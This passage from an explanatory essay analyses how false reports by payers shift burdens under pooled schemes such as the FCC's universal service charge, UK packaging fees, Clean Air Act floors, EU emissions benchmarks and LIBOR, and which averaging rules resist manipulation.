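Between the last quarters of 2025 and 2026, the fund's needs fell by about 6% and reported revenue fell by about 12%. If revenue had stayed at $7.87 billion, the rate would have dropped to roughly 35%. The shrinking base therefore more than accounts for the rate's increase over the year.

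The jump to 48.3% is harder to explain from the rate alone. Revenue could have fallen to roughly $6.3 billion while the fund still needed about $2.03 billion, or the fund's needs could have risen to about $2.24 billion while revenue held at $6.91 billion. Neenan puts the fund at $8 billion a year, or about $2 billion a quarter, which fits the first explanation better, but that figure is too round to rule out the second.

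The FCC can also delay an increase by drawing on unspent money. For the third quarter of 2026, it told USAC to apply $125 million of unused funds to the schools and libraries programme. Without that money, the rate would have been 42.3% instead of 38.8%, slightly above the record set the next quarter. A rate can stay low while the base shrinks, then jump when the spare money runs out, even if no carrier changes its figures that quarter.

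The charge's legal position remains unsettled. *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator* (Neenan, 2026) reported on 1 December that the FCC had asked all 17 judges of the appeals court to reconsider the October ruling against USAC and had warned that the ruling could disrupt the fund immediately.

### Misreported and misclassified telephone revenue

USAC's *Common Findings* gives some evidence about individual carriers, which the fund's totals do not. A common problem in its audits is revenue reported on the wrong line of the annual return. Some carriers list revenue from other services as telecommunications revenue, which makes the base too large. Others leave out revenue from private lines (circuits reserved for one customer) or from internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network, which makes the base too small. Errors in both directions look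 more like confusion than a plan to evade, though a carrier that wanted to evade could leave out the same revenue on purpose.

Williams Adley's *USF Contributions Audit* (2024), prepared for the FCC's inspector general, concluded that USAC had effective controls to ensure that contributions were accurate and timely and that all eligible providers were included. It found weaknesses in how USAC referred possible rule-breakers to the FCC's enforcement staff. The audit assessed USAC's procedures, so it doesn't estimate how much revenue carriers leave out. Weak referrals also make enforcement records a poor guide to under-reporting, because few cases could mean that few carriers under-report or that USAC refers few of those that do.

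The rules give some carriers an unusually strong reason to move revenue between categories. A carrier normally pays on its combined interstate and international revenue, but if less than 12% of that total is interstate, it pays on the interstate part alone. At third-quarter rates, a carrier with $10 million of combined revenue, $1.3 million of it interstate, owes about $2.8 million, more than twice its interstate revenue. If it reported $200,000 of that interstate revenue as international, its interstate share would fall to 11% and it would owe about $0.3 million, a saving of $2.5 million. The FCC acknowledges that a contribution can exceed a carrier's interstate revenue and lets carriers in that position apply for a waiver. Its figures don't show whether any carrier has shifted revenue to get under the 12% line.

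Late corrections cost much less. When a carrier's annual return shows more revenue than its quarterly projections did, USAC bills the difference at the average of the year's two highest quarterly rates, which is 40.4% for 2026. It refunds overpayments at the average of the two lowest, which is 37.3%. A carrier that under-projected by the same amount every quarter would pay about 4% more on the missing revenue than if it had projected correctly. If it under-projected only in the fourth quarter, when the rate was 42.0%, it would pay slightly less than if it had projected correctly. The rule therefore does little to discourage careless forecasts.

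Modest under-reporting could easily go unnoticed in these figures. If carriers had hidden 1% of the true base in the fourth quarter of 2026, full reporting would have produced a rate of about 41.4% instead of 42.0%. Under-reporting could explain the whole fall in revenue since the previous year only if carriers had started hiding almost $1 billion more per quarter, which seems very unlikely when so many customers have been leaving ordinary telephone services. USAC publishes the names of the companies that filed or should have filed, so competitors can at least look for companies that didn't file.

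### Packaging fees and several pools at once

Producer-responsibility schemes charge companies for dealing with the packaging they put on the market. Under the UK scheme, which began charging for 2025–26, the fees cover what local councils spend on collecting and treating household packaging waste. Producers report the weight of packaging they supply, by material. For each material, the scheme's administrator, PackUK, divides the cost of handling it by the reported tonnage to get a fee per tonne. Glass, plastic, paper and other materials therefore each have a separate levy, based on a separate pool of reports.

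The UK's published packaging fees changed considerably before the first bills went out. Between the environment department's estimates in December 2024 and the fees set in June 2025, the fee per tonne fell from £240 to £192 for glass, from £485 to £423 for plastic, from £215 to £196 for paper and card, and from £435 to £266 for aluminium. The fee for fibre-based composites, such as drinks cartons, rose slightly, from £455 to £461.

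If the cost of handling glass had stayed the same, a fall from £240 to £192 would mean that reported tonnage had risen by 25%. For aluminium the increase would have been 64%. The country can't have started using that much more aluminium packaging in six months, so most of the change must have come from revised reports or revised cost estimates. It is impossible to tell from the fees alone how much came from each. Even if reported tonnage did rise, late or corrected reports from honest firms would have had the same effect on the fee as finding firms that had stayed out of the scheme.

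A producer that fails to report raises the fee for the others, just as an unregistered owner in the district would raise the other owners' tax. If firms responsible for 5% of glass packaging failed to report, a glass fee of £192 a tonne would be about £9.60 higher than it should be. But the law exempts producers that have a turnover of £2 million or less or handle 50 tonnes of packaging or less. Councils collect those firms' packaging too. If the cost stays in the total, larger producers pay for it, and the fee rises just as it would if the exempt firms were evading. A count of firms that do not pay would therefore overstate evasion unless it excluded exempt firms.

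Having several pools lets a producer lower its fees by misreporting which material it used, which a single levy doesn't allow. At the first-year fees, a producer that reported a tonne of plastic as card would save £227, before counting its small effect on the two rates. The total weight in its report would still be correct. Other users of plastic would pay more, because the plastic pool would recover the same cost from fewer tonnes, and honest users of card would pay slightly less. A producer could also save the full £423 by reporting a tonne of household plastic packaging as business packaging, which falls outside these fees.

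The UK's four environmental regulators are responsible for finding producers that fail to register or report correctly. Even if they succeed, the fee might not fall, because councils' costs might rise in the same year or producers might switch to lighter packaging. A scheme that fixes its fees for a year also can't pass on a new shortfall as quickly as the FCC, which does so each quarter. If a producer's payments turn out too low after PackUK has set the fee, somebody has to cover the gap until the next fee is set.

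### Evidence that could separate lying from a shrinking base

Let X be the true value of everything the levy should cover, and let b be the fraction of it that reporters falsely leave out. The authority sees R = X(1 − b) and, to raise a fixed sum T, sets the rate at T/[X(1 − b)]. A 12% fall in X therefore raises the rate by the same amount as an increase in b from zero to 12%. Even with a long series of rates, nobody can tell these two causes apart without measuring X independently or checking individual reports.

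A steady rate does not prove that carriers report honestly. If they had concealed the same 10% of their revenue every quarter for twenty years, the rate would have been too high throughout, but the concealment would not have caused any of its increases. Looking for sudden jumps would therefore miss the most established kind of evasion, such as the assessment ratios that New York's property dealers took for granted.

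Suitable outside measures differ by levy. For land, state tax departments eventually used sale prices to estimate local assessment ratios. For telephone revenue, an auditor could compare a carrier's return with its customer bills. For packaging, councils could sort and weigh samples of household waste to estimate how much of each material people throw away, though the samples would include packaging from exempt firms and would weigh more when wet.

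Of the three levies, the property tax has the most direct evidence of false reports. Assessors recorded values far below what the law required, and buyers and sellers knew it. In Ohio, owners declared under oath only a small fraction of the money banks held, although the bank totals can't identify which owners lied. Auditors of the telephone charge have found revenue reported in the wrong category, but they haven't established that carriers put it there to save money. The changes in UK packaging fees between December 2024 and June 2025 are consistent with either widespread non-reporting or none.

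## Thresholds and standards computed from the pool of reports

A false report slightly raises every other payer's bill under a fixed-sum levy, but under a pooled threshold it can impose an entirely new duty on one reporter without affecting most of the others.

Suppose four firms have true values of 160, 120, 80 and 40, and any firm that reports more than 1.25 times the average is inspected every year. If all four report honestly, the average is 100, the cut-off is 125, and only the largest firm is inspected. If that firm reports 100 instead of 160, the average drops to 85 and the cut-off to 106.25. The largest firm then avoids inspection, and the firm that honestly reports 120 is inspected even though its value hasn't changed.

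If the law had fixed the cut-off at 125, the largest firm could have escaped by reporting 125. Under the pooled rule its own lie lowers the cut-off, so it has to lie more. Let n be the number of firms, k the multiple of the average, O the sum of the other firms' reports and r the liar's report. The liar escapes only if r is no more than k(O + r)/n, which rearranges to

r ≤ kO/(n − k).

With O at 240, the largest firm must report about 109 or less to avoid inspection. If it under-reports by less than that, it still faces inspection and can expose its neighbour too. For example, if it reports 140, the cut-off is 118.75, and both it and the firm at 120 face inspection.

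The firm at 120 might respond by falsely declaring 95. The cut-off would then fall to about 98.4, below the largest firm's false figure of 100. The two could keep undercutting each other until the reports are close together. If all four firms report the same figure, none exceeds 1.25 times the average, so none faces inspection. But if all four under-report by the same proportion, the cut-off falls by that proportion too and the largest firm still faces inspection, just as equal under-reporting leaves the bills unchanged under a levy.

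With ten firms of each size, the same single lie lowers the cut-off only to about 123, which catches no one else. The lie can also be smaller, because a firm at 160 can report almost 124 and still escape. As with the levy, having more reporters makes a lie slightly more rewarding for the liar and much less harmful to each honest party.

The harm from a threshold, however, grows in jumps as more firms under-report. If three of the ten largest firms report 100, the cut-off falls to 119.4, so those three escape and all ten honest firms at 120 are caught instead. If only two had under-reported, no honest firm would have been caught. The damage therefore depends on how many honest firms are just below the cut-off, which an authority can't know for certain from reports it doesn't trust.

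The list of systemically important banks uses this kind of cut-off, but expresses it as a share of the total. For four firms, 1.25 times the average is 31.25% of their total. A threshold set at a multiple of AI developers' average reported compute would work the same way. Using the median instead of the average would reduce the effect of the false report in the four-firm example, but the cut-off would still fall to 112.5, and the firm at 120 would still be over it.

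### The Clean Air Act floor

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases the *floor* for its toxic air pollution limits on the best-performing 12% of plants in each category. The EPA says the purpose is to make dirtier plants catch up with cleaner ones. If a category has fewer than 30 plants, the floor is based on the average of the best five, according to section 7412 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2014). Cost does not affect the floor, according to *Sierra Club v. EPA*, a federal appeals court decision published by FindLaw.

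If a category has five plants that emit 10, 10, 12, 14 and 14 units per tonne of output, the floor is their average, 12. The two plants at 14 must cut their emissions by 2, and the others already comply. If one of the plants at 10 reports 2, the floor falls to 10.4. The plant at 12, which reported accurately, then has to cut by 1.6, and the plants at 14 have to cut by 3.6.

The liar gains if the stricter limit forces its competitors to buy equipment. It doesn't need a looser limit because it complied to begin with, and it still complies with the limit it has distorted, since its true emissions of 10 are below 10.4. Even if it reported zero, the floor would fall only to 10, which it would still meet. A later inspection could show that its original figure was false, but wouldn't find it in breach of the standard.

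A plant at 14 has the opposite incentive. If it reports 24 while the EPA is collecting data, the floor rises to 14, and neither of the two dirtiest plants has to cut its emissions. This works because the category has only five plants, so the EPA averages all of them. In a category of 100, it averages the cleanest 12, and a dirty plant outside that group can't raise the floor by exaggerating its emissions.

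Setting the floor from the best performers protects it better against exaggerated emissions than against understated ones. Suppose the cleanest 12 plants average 10, and the dirtiest of them emits 11. If another plant in the category falsely reports 2, it takes the dirtiest plant's place and the floor falls by 0.75. A clean plant can raise the floor by exaggerating, but only by a limited amount, because the next cleanest plant replaces it in the group. If a plant at 8 reports 20 and its replacement emits 11, the floor rises by 0.25.

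A floor can be based on only a few plants even in a fairly large category. Twelve percent of 30 is 3.6, so the floor for a category of 30 plants would be based on about four, fewer than for a category of 29. For new plants, the limit must be at least as strict as what the single "best controlled similar source" achieves in practice. In the five-plant example, a false report of 2 would lower the new-plant floor from 10 to 2, a level no plant has reached.

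The 12% rule covers only plants "for which the Administrator has emissions information", and the EPA doesn't have measurements from every plant. Lawsuits have therefore focused on which data it uses. In an earlier *Sierra Club v. EPA*, decided in 1999 under a similar rule for incinerators, environmental groups objected that the agency had estimated the performance of medical waste incinerators partly from their state permit limits. A plant may emit much less than its permit allows, so permit limits can make the floor too loose. The court told the EPA to explain its method better. In *White Stallion Energy Center v. EPA* (2014), industry groups argued that the agency had made the mercury floor for power plants too strict by seeking data from the plants it expected to be cleanest. The court found the EPA's approach reasonable. Both cases show how much the agency's choice of data matters, but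 they don't show that plants lied.

### European benchmarks

The EU Emissions Trading System requires companies to hand over one allowance for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Companies buy many of these allowances at auction, but industrial plants receive some free so that production doesn't move to countries with weaker climate rules. According to *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026), the EU calculates a plant's free allowances for most products by multiplying a *benchmark* by the plant's past output, and then by a percentage that is lower for industries less likely to move abroad. The benchmark is based on the average emissions per tonne of product at the most efficient 10% of installations.

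The 2026–2030 benchmark for grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of cement, is 0.656 allowances per tonne. A plant that had produced a million tonnes a year would get 656,000 free allowances before other adjustments. If it emitted 750,000 tonnes, it would have to obtain the other 94,000. A lower benchmark makes the plant buy more allowances but, unlike a Clean Air Act limit, doesn't prohibit any of its emissions.

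The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets out the latest update. The Commission compares the best plants' average for 2021 and 2022 with a starting value that dates from 2007–2008. It works out the yearly reduction over those 14 years and extends it to 20. If B is the starting value and A is the new average, the benchmark is therefore

B − (20/14)(B − A).

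The formula sets the benchmark at 0.656, below the 0.689 that the best clinker plants averaged. The formula also magnifies errors, because every 0.01 that a false report takes off the average lowers the benchmark by about 0.014.

Suppose ten plants make up the most efficient 10% for a product, and every plant makes a million tonnes of product a year. One of the ten understates its emissions by 100,000 tonnes in both 2021 and 2022, so it hands over 200,000 fewer allowances for those years. The average falls by 0.01 tonnes of emissions per tonne of product. As a result, every plant, including those outside the most efficient 10%, loses about 14,300 free allowances a year, or 71,400 over the five years from 2026. The under-reporting plant still has a net gain of about 128,600 allowances.

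Exaggerating emissions would raise the benchmark, but the plant would have to hand over allowances for tonnes it never emitted. With the same numbers, it would spend 200,000 to gain 71,400. No plant has a reason to do this alone, although the sector as a whole would gain because every other plant would also receive 71,400.

A plant that makes several products can avoid that cost by assigning more of its emissions to one product and less to another. Its total stays correct and it hands over the same number of allowances, but two benchmarks can change. Dividing emissions between processes often requires judgment, so a favourable split isn't necessarily dishonest. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1312* (2026), which approved the plant data for 2026–2030, reports that officials paid particular attention to this division. For seven benchmarks, including those for ammonia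 and hydrogen, the Commission left out plants whose emissions it couldn't determine precisely and consistently.

Some benchmarks do not respond to small reporting errors because every benchmark must fall by between 6% and 50% over the 20-year period, whatever the plants report. The best performers under the heat benchmark, which covers processes without their own product benchmark, averaged only 7.2 tonnes per terajoule, but the 50% limit kept the benchmark at 31.2. Any average up to about 40 would have given the same result. The benchmark for hot metal, the molten iron used to make steel, fell by the minimum 6%, to 1.248, even though the best plants' average of 1.360 was above the starting value. Steelmakers would therefore have gained nothing by reporting even higher emissions.

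The EU scheme also sets a threshold from pooled reports: a plant whose emissions per tonne exceed the 80th percentile for its product can lose 20% of its free allowances unless it has an approved plan for reaching climate neutrality. Roughly the same share of plants falls above a percentile however they report, so each plant that escapes the threshold by under-reporting pushes about one other plant over it. For example, if the dirtiest of ten plants falsely claims average emissions, the third dirtiest becomes one of the two highest reported emitters. With a cut-off at 1.25 times the average, under-reporting can push ten honest firms over the line or none.

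### The correction factor

The EU also limits the total number of free allowances. If the plants' combined entitlements exceed the limit, the Commission cuts them all by the same proportion. It calls the fraction that remains the *cross-sectoral correction factor*. With a factor of 90%, a plant entitled to 100 allowances receives 90.

This is a fixed-sum levy in reverse, because the plants share a fixed benefit instead of a fixed cost. Suppose four plants are each entitled to 100 allowances and the limit is 360. The factor is 90%, so each receives 90. If one plant overstates its past output and claims 150, total claims rise to 450 and the factor falls to 80%. That plant then receives 120, a gain of 30, while the other three receive 80 each, a combined loss of 30.

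If the limit were 500, the same lie would not reduce the other plants' allowances, because total claims would still be within the limit. The liar would receive 150 and the others 100 each, and governments would have fewer allowances to auction. The scheme therefore works like a fixed-rate tax until claims reach the limit and like a fixed-sum levy after that.

In 2013 the Commission set the factor for the following eight years. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) overturned the original values, which appear in its judgment and are rounded here.

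| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.27% | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.30% | 87.61% | 85.90% | 84.17% | 82.44% |

The limit for 2013 was about 809 million allowances, so a factor of 94.27% means claims came to about 858 million. A plant that falsely claimed another million allowances would have received about 940,000 of them and reduced everyone else's allocation by about 0.1%.

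National authorities collect each plant's figures, calculate its preliminary allocation and submit a list to the Commission, so a government that accepts generous figures brings more allowances to its own industry. The Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Borealis Polyolefine GmbH v. Minister for Land, Forestry, Environment, and Water Management* describes the correction factor as a response to governments overestimating what their firms were due. That fits the incentive, but honest mistakes in the same direction would inflate the totals in the same way.

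### What went wrong in Borealis

Borealis and OMV, two companies with plants in Austria, challenged the factor in an Austrian court, and other companies brought similar cases elsewhere. They argued that the Commission had set the limit too low. The national courts referred the question to the Court of Justice.

To calculate the 2013 limit, the Commission had multiplied the total number of allowances by industry's share of past emissions, which gave about 688 million. It then added 122 million for emissions that the trading system would cover only from 2013, using information from national governments. Where governments had no verified figures for 2005–2007, it estimated them by working backwards from later years.

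Governments had supplied different kinds of data for that second part. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) explained in its press release that some had included emissions from new activities at plants already in the system, while others had not. The Commission had used the mixed figures, and the Court declared the factor invalid. The Court didn't know whether the correct limit would be higher or lower. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Kokott, had concluded that companies had received too many free allowances, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

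The later correction supported Kokott. It lowered the limit that companies had sued to raise. López Hernández gives the revised factor for 2020 as 78.01%, down from 82.44%. A plant entitled to 100,000 allowances before the factor was applied would have received about 4,400 fewer that year.

The correction didn't apply to earlier years. The European Commission (2017) noted that the old factor became invalid only on 1 March 2017 and that nobody could challenge earlier measures based on it. Plants that received too many allowances before the change could therefore keep them, and governments couldn't recover the lost auction revenue. The EU budget corrections of 2014, by contrast, went back to 2002 for most states.

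The error arose because governments had reported different things under the same heading and the Commission had added them together, which could happen without anyone lying. Companies also had trouble checking the result. The Dutch Council of State, which referred one of the cases, observed that the companies before it had not been able to see all the relevant data.

### The rules for 2026–2030

Plants have received their full calculated allocations since 2021 because the factor has been 100%. The European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1862 de la Comisión* (2026) keeps it there until 2030. The yearly limits fall from 432 million allowances in 2026 to 319 million in 2030 and total about 1.94 billion over the five years, but the decision's figures imply claims of about 2.35 billion. The Commission will cover the gap with 126 million unused allowances from 2021–2025 and 289 million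 from a special buffer. Without these, the average factor would have been roughly 82%.

The buffer holds 368 million allowances, so about 79 million remained after this calculation. False claims up to that amount, about 3% of the total, could therefore have succeeded without reducing any honest plant's allocation. Governments would have borne the cost, because they can't auction allowances they have given away.

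That spare room may already be gone. The new benchmarks cut allocations by more than 16% on average in 2026 compared with 2021, according to López Hernández, and the heat and fuel benchmarks each fell by 34%. After complaints from industry and several governments, the Commission proposed in July to raise the heat and fuel benchmarks again (European Parliament, 2026). In November, governments and Parliament provisionally agreed on about 121 million extra allowances (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*). About 88 million of these would come from allowances available under existing rules, more than the 79 million left in the buffer. Both institutions still have to approve the agreement.

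If later claims did trigger the factor, plants among the most efficient 10% for their benchmark would be exempt from the cut. That would give a plant just outside this group another reason to understate its emissions. The remaining plants would also have to take a larger cut to stay within the same total.

EU rules require an accredited verifier to examine a plant's data, but the plant chooses and pays the verifier. The national authority then reviews the data and sends it to the Commission. For 2026–2030, the Commission checked each plant's submission for consistency and compared it with others in the same sector. It looked more closely at risky cases that affected the benchmarks, using emissions per tonne as one criterion. It accepted the lists from 25 countries in full and rejected one plant each from Spain and Sweden. Both plants burned too much sustainable biomass to qualify for the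 system, so the rejections are weak evidence of how often plants misstate their emissions.

A verifier can confirm that a plant followed its reporting instructions, but the instructions in *Borealis* allowed different readings. The total would have been wrong even if every figure had been accurate.

### Which way each lie runs

The same false figure can help a reporter under one rule and hurt it under another. In the table, "emissions" means emissions per unit of output, and the correction factor is below 100%.

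| Design | Who gains by reporting too little | Who gains by reporting too much |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sum levy | A payer that wants a smaller bill | Nobody directly, though it would lower the other payers' bills |
| Pooled threshold | A firm above the cut-off, if it reports low enough to escape | Nobody directly, though it could lift the cut-off above a neighbour |
| Clean Air Act floor (emissions) | A clean plant that wants stricter limits for competitors | A plant that would otherwise have to cut emissions, if its figure counts towards the floor |
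| EU benchmark (emissions) | A plant that wants to hand over fewer allowances | The whole sector, though the plant that exaggerates usually loses |
| EU correction factor (past output) | Nobody directly, though it would leave more for other plants | A plant that wants more free allowances |

The typical lie under the correction factor is an exaggeration, so an authority that looks only for suspiciously low figures would miss it. The EU uses the same plant data for several purposes, so a lie about one figure can have side effects. A plant that exaggerates its output to claim more allowances also makes its emissions per tonne look lower. If that places it among the most efficient 10%, it lowers the benchmark for every plant in its sector, as well as reducing the correction factor for plants in other sectors.

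### The ratchet effect

A reporter may also distort its figures because a good result this year would lead to a harder target next year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models a firm that earns a bonus for beating its target and an authority that bases the next target partly on the firm's latest result.

Suppose a plant earns 1 for every tonne by which it beats its emissions target, and each year the authority moves the target halfway towards the plant's last result. If the plant cuts one extra tonne this year, it earns 1 now. The tighter target then costs it 0.50 next year, 0.25 the year after, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, those losses are worth about 0.83 today, so the extra cut earns the plant only 0.17 overall. The plant might exaggerate its emissions to hide the improvement, or not bother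 to improve.

That harms the environment and misleads the authority, but it shifts no burden to other plants, because the target applies only to the plant that reported. Under a pooled standard, most of the loss falls on the other plants. If five plants share a target that moves halfway towards their average result, one plant's extra tonne tightens the target by 0.10 tonnes in the first year. That plant keeps about 0.83 of its reward, and each of the other four loses about 0.17.

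The standard is meant to impose that loss when the improvement is real, because it pushes the other plants to catch up. But the others lose just as much if the improvement was falsely reported, and they are then trying to match a level that no plant has reached. A plant in a small pool also still faces some of the ratchet. López Hernández notes that only the five most efficient hydrogen plants would have received their full allocation free in 2021–2025, so an improvement by one of them could noticeably lower its own later benchmark.

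## What changes when there are few reporters

A reporter can gain from a false figure by shrinking the base on which it pays or by moving the shared rate, threshold or standard in its own favour. Adding reporters makes the shared number harder to move but does not reduce the incentive to shrink the base.

In a fixed-sum levy these two effects partly offset each other, so the first hidden unit saves the owner t(1 − s), where t is the rate and s is the owner's share of the reported total. As the pool grows, s shrinks and the saving approaches t. A larger pool therefore reduces what each honest owner loses to any one liar, but it doesn't make lying less attractive.

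Under a pooled standard, a plant's only reason to lie can be to change the standard itself. Suppose competing plants must all meet the average of their reported emissions, and a clean plant understates its emissions by 8 units to burden its rivals. The standard falls by 2 units with four plants but by only 0.08 with 100, so in the larger pool the lie is hardly worth the risk. The effect depends on the number of reports in the calculation, which under the Clean Air Act's five-source floor can be much smaller than the number of plants in the category.

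### How far one report can move the result

If an authority uses the mean of n reports, a report that is wrong by d moves the result by d/n, and d can be any size. Authorities concerned about this often discard the highest and lowest reports. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of reports from each end and averages the rest, while a median keeps only the middle. An *order statistic* is the report at a chosen rank, such as the third lowest.

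Suppose eight banks quote interest rates from 2.00 to 2.07 in steps of 0.01, and the authority drops two quotes at each end. It averages 2.02, 2.03, 2.04 and 2.05, which gives 2.035. Now suppose the top bank quotes 1.99 instead of 2.07. The authority discards that quote, but it still shifts the rank of every other quote. The quote of 2.05 is now among the top two and is dropped, 2.01 enters the average, and the result falls to 2.025.

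| Rule | All honest | Top bank quotes 1.99 | Top bank quotes 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.035 | 2.025 | 1.901 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.035 | 2.025 | 2.025 |
| Median | 2.035 | 2.025 | 2.025 |
| Third-lowest quote | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Lowest quote | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The trimmed mean and the median do no better than the plain mean against a modest lie. They help only against an extreme one, because the honest quotes limit how far it can move the result. Using the lowest quote gives no such protection against a low lie.

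When k quotes drop out at each end, a bank that moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the trimmed mean by

(x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎ − x₍ₖ₎)/(n − 2k),

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest honest quote. In the example this is (2.05 − 2.01)/4, or 0.01. With evenly spaced quotes the answer is always one step, however many quotes the authority drops. If the honest quotes bunch in the middle, heavier trimming helps, and the median is the hardest to move. If they split into two camps, the order reverses. With four banks at 2.00 and four at 2.07, one bank that switches camps lowers the mean by 0.009, the trimmed mean by 0.018 and the median by 0.035.

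### LIBOR's panels and the banks' motives

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a family of interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012). Each business day, the banks on a panel estimated what they would have to pay for a loan, and the administrator calculated a trimmed mean of their estimates.

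The LIBOR panels had between 6 and 18 banks. Until February 2011 the US dollar panel had 16, and the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest quotes, according to *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR and EURIBOR* (2012) by the FSA, the UK's financial regulator at the time. Euribor, a similar rate for euro loans, had at least 40 banks and dropped 15% of the quotes at each end.

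A bank paid no charge on its LIBOR quote, but HM Treasury identified two reasons for a false one: to look creditworthy and to support trading positions. Panel size didn't affect the first motive. The administrator published every bank's quote each day, so a bank that admitted to high borrowing costs risked looking weak, and a low quote would have hidden that weakness just as well on a panel of 100. Panel size did matter for trading, because a bank whose contracts paid out more when LIBOR rose needed to move the published rate itself.

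Regulators found many attempts to do so. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), concluded that Barclays had based dollar quotes on its own swaps traders' requests from at least mid-2005 until autumn 2007, and occasionally into 2009. The FSA counted at least 173 requests at the bank concerning dollar LIBOR, 58 concerning Euribor and 26 concerning yen LIBOR (Mortgage Solutions, 2012). Traders evidently tried with Euribor too, despite its larger panel.

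Some traders also tried to influence other banks' quotes. The FSA documented at least 2,000 improper requests at UBS, according to The Global Treasurer's *UBS to Pay US$1.5bn in Fines for Libor Rate Manipulation* (2012). The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2012), attributed most of the requests it examined to one trader in Tokyo, who also contacted employees at other banks and independent brokers. Brokers were useful because they spoke regularly to several banks on the yen panel. The FCA's *Final Notice* states that four UBS traders colluded with brokers to influence those banks' quotes. The Royal Bank of Scotland also tried to influence other banks, according to the FCA's *RBS fined £87.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR*.

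These findings establish that people tried to distort the quotes, but a count of requests can't show how far the published rate moved. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) found that banks changed rank so often from day to day that an outsider could hardly pick out a false quote. The paper also reviews earlier statistical work, which is suggestive at best. One study found quotes bunched near the cut-offs for trimming. A manipulator would aim for that point, because a quote beyond it attracts suspicion without moving the rate further. Another study compared LIBOR with other borrowing rates and with the price of insurance against bank defaults, and found no clear evidence of manipulation.

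### What a false LIBOR quote could do

Eisl and colleagues therefore estimated how much a false quote could have moved the rate. For each of 1,895 days between January 2005 and June 2012, they took the actual quotes for three-month loans, raised the lowest one to match the highest, and recalculated the rate. They repeated this with the three lowest quotes to simulate collusion. The table gives the average effect in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

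| Rule and number of false quotes | Australian dollar LIBOR, 7–8 banks | US dollar LIBOR, 16–18 banks | Euribor, at least 37 banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, one | 1.46 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Trimmed mean, one | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Median, one | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Mean, three | 3.28 | 1.88 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean, three | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Median, three | 3.82 | 1.14 | 0.27 |

A single false quote moved the Australian rate more than six times as far as it moved Euribor under the trimmed mean that both rates used. The euro banks' quotes were on average more spread out than those on the two LIBOR panels, so closer agreement among the euro banks can't explain the difference.

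Moving the rate by a fraction of a basis point could be worth millions of euros to a bank. Eisl and colleagues cite a calculation by Deutsche Bank that, in September 2008, it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point. A move of 0.45 basis points would therefore have been worth about €31 million. Banks could also move the rate further during the financial crisis, when honest quotes were further apart. Three colluding banks could have moved dollar LIBOR by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and by 2.15 afterwards.

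These estimates treat the recorded quotes as honest, although some weren't, and assume that the bank with the most room to lie is the one that lies. They measure how much a bank could have moved the rate rather than how much any bank did. A separate simulation in *The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates* also showed that a single bank could strongly influence the rate.

HM Treasury considered switching to the median but decided against it, arguing that without the smoothing effect of an average, each bank would have more power over the result. Eisl and colleagues found the opposite on average in all three panels when one bank lied. On a given day, either formula can be easier to move, depending on the gaps between quotes. On 29 June 2012 the Australian quotes were 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03. If the lowest bank had quoted 4.03 instead, the trimmed mean would have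 risen by 0.8 basis points and the median by 1.0. But over seven years of quotes the median was harder for one bank to move, and that evidence counts for more than the Treasury's general argument. *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2017), the journal version, also concludes that a different formula could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation.

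Another proposal was to trim the quotes and then pick one of the rest at random. A bank would never know whether its quote would count, which HM Treasury saw as the main benefit. Eisl and colleagues found that a lie had about the same average effect as under the trimmed mean, but that its effect was less predictable.

### What replaced LIBOR

In 2012, HM Treasury chose to reform LIBOR instead of replacing it. It recommended checking quotes against records of real loans and cutting the number of published rates from 150 to as few as 20, which would remove several of the currencies with the smallest panels. It also wanted more banks on the remaining panels and asked for a legal power to compel them to join.

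The 20 banks remaining on the reformed LIBOR panel agreed to keep submitting quotes only until the end of 2021, according to the FCA, though dollar quotes continued until mid-2023. Overnight rates calculated from transactions, including SOFR for dollars and SONIA for sterling, have largely replaced LIBOR.

A trader has to trade at a bad price to distort a transaction-based rate, whereas a false quote costs nothing unless somebody detects it. But the rate is still a pooled figure, and HM Treasury warned that when trading is thin, a few deals at unusual prices can move it. It also warned that such manipulation may be harder to monitor because people outside the panel can attempt it too.

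### What Moulin proved about medians

Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if no reporter can gain from a false report, whatever the others report. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies which rules are strategyproof when a group has to choose one number.

Suppose three tenants share a heating system and prefer 18, 20 and 23 degrees. If the landlord sets the temperature to the mean of their requests, it is 20.3, and the tenant who wants 23 can raise it to 22.7 by claiming to want 30. The median is 20, and claiming 30 doesn't change it. That tenant can move the median only by asking for less than 20, which makes the room colder.

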